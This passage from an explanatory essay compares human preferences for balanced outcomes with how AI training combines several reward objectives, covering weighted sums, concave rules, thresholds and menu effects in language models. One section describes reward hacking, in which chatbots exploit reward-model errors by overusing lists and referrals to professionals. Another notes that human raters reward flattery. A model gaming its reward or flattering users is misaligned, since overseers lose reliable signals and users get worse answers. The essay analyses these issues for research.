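The shopper might also be happy with both choices. Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes inconsistent behaviour that people endorse from inconsistent behaviour they regard as a mistake. Someone who thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake will take a medium slice when there is a larger one, but may leave the same slice when it is the largest. This person isn't confused, and correcting the choice would disregard something they care about. But their preference is about how to behave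 when choosing, so it isn't evidence that a medium slice is the best outcome.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion seems the safest starting point for a rule that scores outcomes, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which choices were mistakes. Correcting for errors is easier to justify when the irrelevant feature is obvious, for example if two ratings match only because of the scales used. Infante and colleagues may well be right that there is no preference to recover when people have never thought about a trade-off.

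### Checks for a claimed preference for balance

A preference for balanced outcomes should survive changes that leave the outcomes themselves alone.

| What the researcher changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The menu, so that the balanced option is sometimes in the middle and sometimes at one end | The ranking of any two options that appear on every menu |
| The units of one dimension, after explaining the conversion | The outcome people choose, even if its scores no longer match |
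| The list of values, for example by splitting health into physical and mental health | The total weight on health |
| The starting point, so that the same final outcomes look like gains or losses | The final outcome people choose |
| What people know about their own choices, by showing them any that conflict | The preference for the balanced outcome |

Failing the units test is the strongest evidence against a stable preference, because only the numbers have changed. In the menu and list tests, the experimenter should tell participants that any new option or category was chosen arbitrarily, so that they don't treat it as information.

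Failing the test on gains and losses is easier to excuse, because a loss may really matter more to someone than an equal gain. Even after correcting for the menu, Beauchamp and colleagues needed very different curvatures for gains (0.45) and losses (−0.11). In their model, a negative number for losses means that each extra dollar lost hurts slightly more than the last, so utility was concave on both sides but much more curved for gains. The difference may be partly because only gains involved real money. The gambles over money and years of life showed a sharper reversal, though they did not hold final outcomes constant. If people fail this test, a rule based only on final outcomes can't describe their preferences, although they might still like balance from any given starting point.

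In the test on reflection, the experimenter should let people keep both of their conflicting choices and record which one they change, if any. If people abandon the balanced option once they see the conflict, the other options on offer probably made it attractive. If they keep it and change the other choice, the case for a real preference is much stronger.

Passing all five tests shows that a preference is stable, but not that it is a preference for balance. Someone who adds up fixed values for pay and free time, and always takes the job with the higher total, would pass them all. The tests therefore need to include choices like the one between job A and job B, where the balanced option has a lower total. They also need enough participants, because a small experiment can be too imprecise to detect an effect of the menu.

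## How AI objectives combine several values

Engineers who train an AI system on several values have to choose an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone has run these checks on people's preferences. A chatbot's developers may want helpful, harmless and accurate answers, but the usual training methods train a model to increase a single number. Scalarization combines the separate scores for these qualities into that number.

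### Reward models and the weighted sum

The scores usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, for example which is more helpful. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, that predicts these choices. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's reward − A's reward))

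If 90% of people prefer A to B, A's reward is 2.2 points higher, and if 99% do, it is 4.6 points higher. Training then changes the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

When each value has its own reward model, developers usually add up the rewards with fixed weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) states the objective in this form:

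w₁ × (average of reward 1) + … + wₙ × (average of reward n) − penalty for changing the model

According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of training on several objectives combine the rewards into one number. Some adjust the weights on the rewards during training instead of keeping them fixed.

The weighted sum is popular partly because it needs no new methods. Training on a weighted sum is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out. The exchange rates are also easy to state. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gaining one point of the first reward always makes up for losing 1.5 points of the second.

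But fixing the weights in advance has a drawback. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers two sets of weights that favour different answers. A model trained hard enough on one set will do worse, when judged by the other set, than a system that keeps the scores separate and applies the weights when it picks among finished answers. Any other rule fixed in advance, including a concave one, would have the same problem.

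### Concave rules in experiments

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, proposed several concave rules that give priority to low scores without ignoring high ones. Their most successful rule replaces each score x as follows and then adds up the results:

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 points counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 points counts as −19.1, so a large gain on one objective rarely makes up for a large loss on another.

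They tested the rule in four small grid worlds. In each, an agent received one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects, such as leaving dropped bottles on the floor. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how well it really did. The table shows this score after training. The last column is for a weighted sum in which the reward for avoiding side effects counts 100 times as much.

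| Task | Equal-weight sum | Soft maximin | Threshold on side effects | Sum with side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Pushing a box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Soft maximin did much better than the equal-weight sum on two tasks and somewhat better on a third. But when side effects counted for more, the weighted sum did at least as well as soft maximin on all four tasks. So equal weights were a poor choice here, and the experiments provide little evidence that the rule needs to be concave. Soft maximin did beat the threshold rule on three of the four tasks while the agent was still learning.

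Another experiment is better evidence for concavity. An agent had to collect food and drink from different places, and each supply ran down while the agent collected the other. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource and neglected the other, but with soft maximin or an older concave rule, it alternated between them.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied a concave rule to chatbots. They compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward gives the chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. They take the logarithm of this chance for each value and add up the logarithms:

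objective = log(chance of beating the reference on helpfulness) + log(chance of beating the reference on harmlessness)

Adding the chances' logarithms ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the chances, so this is a Nash product with chances in place of scores. Wang and colleagues instead derive it from the chance that an answer is good enough on both properties, which equals the product if people judge the two independently. Their example compares two answers with the same total reward.

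| Answer | Beats the reference on helpfulness | Beats the reference on harmlessness | Sum of rewards above the reference | Product of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.4 | 0.45 |

Researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on about 86,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared their concave rule for combining the two values with the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a success if a separate reward model scored it above the original model's median answer on both values. The concave rule produced more successes, and its answers more often had similar scores on the two values. This is evidence that the rule does what its designers intended, but not that people prefer the results, because the definition of success already required an answer to do well on both values.

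*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), a broader comparison from the same year, trained separate reward models for 12 principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and the geometric mean. Every combination did better than a single reward model for everything, but the differences between the seven were indistinguishable from noise. The principles may have agreed too often for the choice of rule to matter, as with the domains of life satisfaction in the Mexican survey. The comparison of the seven also used GPT-2-medium, a weak model even then.

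### Balanced answers or balanced averages

A concave rule can apply to each answer or to a model's average scores, and this choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one chatbot's answers always score 60 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, while another's alternate between (95, 35) and (35, 95). Multiplying the two scores for each answer and averaging the products puts the first chatbot ahead, 3,600 to 3,325. But the second chatbot averages 65 on both values, so multiplying the average scores puts it ahead, 4,225 to 3,600.

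The rules tested by Wang and colleagues and by Williams apply to each answer. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study rules that apply to the averages. They give the example of α-fair utility, which adds up the following for each objective:

(average total reward)^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α)

This is the family of rules described at the start, with r equal to 1 − α.

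In most of the experiments on human preferences, people judged one outcome at a time, such as a single phone or a single way of ending a war. The results are therefore more relevant to rules that apply to each answer than to rules that apply to the average across answers. A person who wants every answer to be both useful and safe doesn't get that from a chatbot whose answers are useless half the time and dangerous the other half.

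### Four reasons to use a concave rule

Only one of the reasons researchers give for using concave rules depends on how people choose between values. Smith and colleagues argue that people are generally loss averse, and that an AI system serving human values should be too. This is a weak basis for a particular formula, because the measured strength of loss aversion can change with the range of options on a price list, and people who avoided correlated gains of money and years of life sought correlated losses.

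Wang and colleagues explain how a concave rule could also reduce reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on the raw reward can make the second answer ten times as likely relative to the first, although few people would notice a difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. After the logarithmic transformation, the increase is only about 1%.

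Their experiments support this explanation. Models trained on the raw reward increasingly formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, and the transformation greatly reduced both. But the transformation also helped when they trained on helpfulness alone, with no other value to balance. This result supports limiting how much a very high reward can count, which is a different aim from keeping several values close together.

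With several values, concavity can make a flawed measure more harmful. A concave rule gives the most weight to improving the lowest score. If that score is low only because its reward model is mistaken, training will focus on satisfying the mistaken model. Smith and colleagues suggest that spreading optimization pressure across several measures could make each one harder to exploit, but they did not test this.

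Some researchers, including Bao, Huang and colleagues in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), favour nonlinear rules because a weighted sum can't select every reasonable outcome. Suppose the only options score (60, 60), (95, 35) and (35, 95) on two values. No option is worse than another on both values, but no set of weights makes (60, 60) the best. One of the lopsided options always has a weighted average of at least 65, while (60, 60) always has 60. Multiplying the two scores selects (60, 60), because its product is 3,600 and the others' is 3,325.

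This objection is strongest for decisions that happen once. If a system can alternate between the two lopsided outcomes, it can average (65, 65), which is better than (60, 60) on both dimensions. A weighted sum still doesn't guarantee an even mixture, because with equal weights it scores the mixture the same as either lopsided outcome. Rules based on a target level for each objective are an alternative to concave rules. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) notes that they can reach any outcome unless another is better on every objective.

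The remaining reason is fairness. Engineers use α-fair utility to share a network's capacity among its users, treating each user's service as a separate objective. Smith and colleagues likewise suggest that each objective could represent a different person's preferences. Here, concavity protects people who would otherwise get very little. The Nash-product study supports such a rule, but only for groups of people.

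### The case for adding up

Several researchers justify weighted sums with a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the theorem requires that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Society's preferences must also treat everyone alike, and society must be indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Under these conditions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a version with weights to justify considering only weighted sums when training AI on many people's preferences.

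The theorem is about adding up different people's utilities. Like Harsanyi's argument about the veil of ignorance, it leaves open how values should combine within each person's utility.

We could apply the theorem to values by treating health and wealth as if each were a person with its own preferences. But the indifference condition would then require everyone to be indifferent between two gambles, because each good is equally likely in both. The first gives an even chance of either money or extra years of life, and the second gives an even chance of both or neither. In the experiment by Attema and colleagues, people usually chose the first when gains were at stake. Even if we accepted the condition, it would allow an objective that adds the square roots of the scores, because it requires adding the utility of each value, and that utility could rise more and more slowly as the score increases.

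The better argument for a weighted sum is that developers understand it, it works with standard training methods, and they can adjust the weights when the results look wrong. The grid-world results suggest that changing the weights can sometimes achieve what a concave rule was meant to achieve. However, one set of weights may not suit every situation, as with the agent that needed both food and drink.

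### When a value should be a limit

Bao and colleagues criticise weighted sums because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. They recommend strict priorities or hard constraints for matters such as safety, legality and privacy. A concave rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal has a 1% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, while a dangerous answer has a 99% chance on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness. Multiplying each pair gives 0.0099 for the refusal and 0.0495 for the dangerous answer, so the concave rule favours the dangerous answer, much as the square-root rule favoured bombing some civilians in the war dilemma.

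*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common alternative, in which developers maximise a weighted sum of some objectives and require each of the others to reach a threshold. If the threshold applies to the average over all answers, a model can meet it while occasionally giving a very harmful answer, as long as its other answers are safe enough.

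A strict threshold can also make learning harder. In the task with breakable bottles, the threshold rule gave the agent almost no reason to deliver any bottles until it had learned to avoid dropping them. In some runs it stopped making progress on deliveries after about 2,000 attempts and didn't catch up with soft maximin until about 4,000. Smith and colleagues accept that giving safety such priority may still be right when safety is a requirement and performance is optional.

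In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) objects to all of these rules because each one ranks every pair of outcomes. Philosophers have shown that some plausible principles about populations contradict each other, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all. A soft minimum doesn't avoid this, because it still sets a rate of exchange between the objectives. Eckersley suggests letting an AI system leave some comparisons unsettled and ask for human supervision. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's approach to conflicting choices and has the same weakness, because the comparison a system needs in order to act may be one of those left unsettled.

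### Units, zero points and training costs

Rewards from human comparisons have no natural zero. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the model uses only the differences between rewards. But if the rewards for different values are multiplied together, moving a zero point can change which answer has the higher product. Developers who use a concave rule therefore have to choose a zero point for each value, and they can't determine it from the comparisons.

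The choice of reference reward made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues applied their transformation to helpfulness with a reference of zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with the raw reward. The method worked when they chose each prompt's reference from the original model's answers. The reference also acts as a weight. Lowering it for one value makes that value easier to satisfy, so training shifts to the other value sooner.

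The units of reward are also awkward because they measure how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters to them. A lead of 4.6 points means that 99% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether their reason is trivial or serious. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake and only 60% prefer one without a piece of dangerous advice, the spelling mistake lowers the reward by 4.6 points and the dangerous advice lowers it by 0.4.

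Changing the weights in a weighted sum can correct for differences in units, but under soft maximin the units also affect the curvature. A loss of 3 points counts about 14 times as much as a gain of 3. If we divide every score by 100, the same loss counts only 1.03 times as much as the gain, and the rule is almost a plain sum. Smith and colleagues had expected soft maximin to handle rescaled rewards better than the threshold rule, but the results were mixed.

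Concave rules that apply to averages have another drawback, because the value of improving an objective depends on its true average, which training can only estimate from a sample. Even if these estimates are right on average, the value calculated from them can be wrong on average. Suppose an objective's true average is 50 and the rule adds up logarithms, so one more point is worth 1/50, or 0.02. If half of the estimates are 40 and half are 60, the average of 1/40 and 1/60 is about 0.0208, which is 4% too high.

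Ganesh and Aggarwal show that earlier methods needed very large samples to control this error. Halving the distance from the best possible result took about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method combines samples of different sizes and needs only four times as much. They also prove that a simpler method achieves this if the rule is smooth enough, as α-fair utility is when every average stays above some positive level. This largely answers the theoretical objection about data, although a proof about the rate doesn't show how expensive it would be to train a large chatbot this way.

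Tests on language models are still modest. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model with 70 million parameters for helpfulness and safety, and found that its method for concave objectives converged to a stable result. It tracked a weighted combination of the two values, which is linear and therefore concave but not strictly concave. Whether a strictly concave rule would produce better answers remains untested in this experiment.

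### How training data can favour the middle

Developers could avoid choosing a formula by training one reward model on people's overall judgements and letting it learn how they combine values. This would work best if everyone agreed and how much each person valued an answer didn't depend on which other answers were offered. When people disagree, the reward model can favour the middle answer even if no individual is influenced by the alternatives.

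Suppose 55% of people prefer a frank answer to a moderate one and the moderate one to a very cautious one. The other 45% like the moderate answer best, then the cautious one, then the frank one. If the training data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total share of wins.

| Answer | Wins against frank | Wins against moderate | Wins against cautious | Total |
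|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 55% | 55% | 110 |
| Moderate | 45% | – | 100% | 145 |
| Cautious | 45% | 0% | – | 45 |

The moderate answer gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the frank one. If developers had left out the cautious answer, the frank one would have come first. Adding the cautious answer changes the result, as adding the expensive camera did, but here everyone's ranking stays the same.

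This way of ranking is called a Borda count. As *AllotNet* (2026) recounts, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the Bradley–Terry model produces one whenever people's preferences depend on something the model can't observe. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) showed the resulting reversal with simulated preferences. With two options, a model trained by RLHF almost always chose the one that most people preferred. With a third option added, it almost always chose the other of the original two. A different method, based on which options win majority votes, kept the original choice.

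The assumption of fixed values may also fail in real comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where it fails in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The classic compromise effect needs at least three options, so it shouldn't arise when an annotator sees only two answers. But it could arise if annotators rank several answers at once or remember the range of answers they saw earlier.

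*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that the way researchers ask for preferences can also shift the preferences they collect. Experimenters tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a training method assumes, giving some people extra information and changing the question for others. A closer fit could make training more accurate if the formula describes what people want on reflection. But a developer who wanted evidence for a concave rule could also obtain it by teaching annotators to judge that way.

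Some annotators may not have a settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets for inconsistent answers. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not average it out.

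People don't always recognise their own choices either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People noticed only a third to a half of the reversals at the time, and some defended the opposite of what they had originally said. The 2026 study repeated the test with annotators who compare AI answers, and they also missed swapped preferences.

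Developers may not want to copy even a consistent human preference. When Williams estimated the weight of each principle from human choices, only avoiding sycophancy had a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more flattering answers. Separate reward models let developers see this and change the weight. A single reward model for overall quality would have learned the preference for flattery without showing it.

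### Menu effects in AI models

AI models now make some of the comparisons used to train other models, as GPT-3.5 did for Williams, so their own menu effects can enter the training data. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. One candidate for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. Valkanova and Yordanov told the models that the two skills were equally important.

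Both models showed the attraction effect when a third candidate was clearly worse than one of the first two. Valkanova and Yordanov also found strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. Adding a third candidate with one year of the first skill and eight of the second put the candidate with three and six years in the middle, and GPT-4 then chose that candidate more often. Both original candidates had a gap of three years between their skills, so neither was more balanced than the other. The third candidate changed the chosen candidate's position among the options, as in the camera experiment.

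These models are now old, and the experiment was designed to test the attraction effect. A more recent study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), suggests that AI models can react more strongly than people to how options are presented. It tested 17 models on shopping tasks in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of them, a higher product rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 30 to 80 percentage points. Even the effects of about 20 points in models such as GPT-4o Mini were more than four times the human figure. A strong response to ratings could be sensible, but the models also responded strongly to nudges, and two of them chose largely by the order of the options.

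Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested menu dependence much more precisely. They studied Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. Jev classified bank customers' questions, other requests and news stories. They fixed their hypotheses and materials before making 299,463 calls to the model.

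On the two main sets of questions, every kind of added option changed the odds between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed these odds. With 255 options, the typical change was a factor of about 2.8.

The changes went in a different direction from those in the hiring experiment. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, as a second similar camera might take customers from the first, so there was no sign of the attraction effect. Rajput and colleagues did not test the compromise effect. Their tasks also had correct answers, so the results show that the probabilities depend on which options are offered, but not that the model favours balanced outcomes.

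Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence, but the model then chose the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Seeing the alternatives apparently helped the model tell them apart. Developers who use an AI model to compare answers could face the same trade-off, because scoring each answer separately would make the scores more stable but might make them less accurate.

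Experiments on simulated people can't yet settle how real people respond to menus. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used AI to simulate individual Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the simulated and real people in 19 preregistered studies, including some on consumer choices and fairness. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's answers was only 0.20. The simulations' average accuracy score was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The simulated people were also more rational than the real people in some respects, so they might show weaker menu effects.

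### Asking people which rule to use

Developers could ask the public directly how an AI system should combine values, but there seems to be little evidence on this. The health department study and the experiments behind a veil of ignorance were about sharing benefits between people rather than combining values. *AllotNet* tries to learn separate sets of weights for moral judgements about humanitarian aid in different contexts instead of averaging over them, but its test used an artificial population.

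People may find it hard to express their preferences as weights or exponents. Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets them look at possible results instead. A user describes what they want in ordinary language, the system turns this into a rule and finds a solution, and the user asks for changes. Ceyhan tested it with an AI model acting as the user and on past decisions about which courier should deliver which order. The system sometimes misinterpreted a request, so Ceyhan recommends showing users the rule it has chosen and letting them correct it.

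This would help people see what a rule means in practice, but the solutions they have already seen can affect what they ask for next. Someone who has seen one cheap, slow delivery plan and one fast, expensive plan may ask for something in between for the same reasons that shoppers choose the middle camera. A developer could check for this by showing different users different extremes and seeing whether they still choose the same plan.
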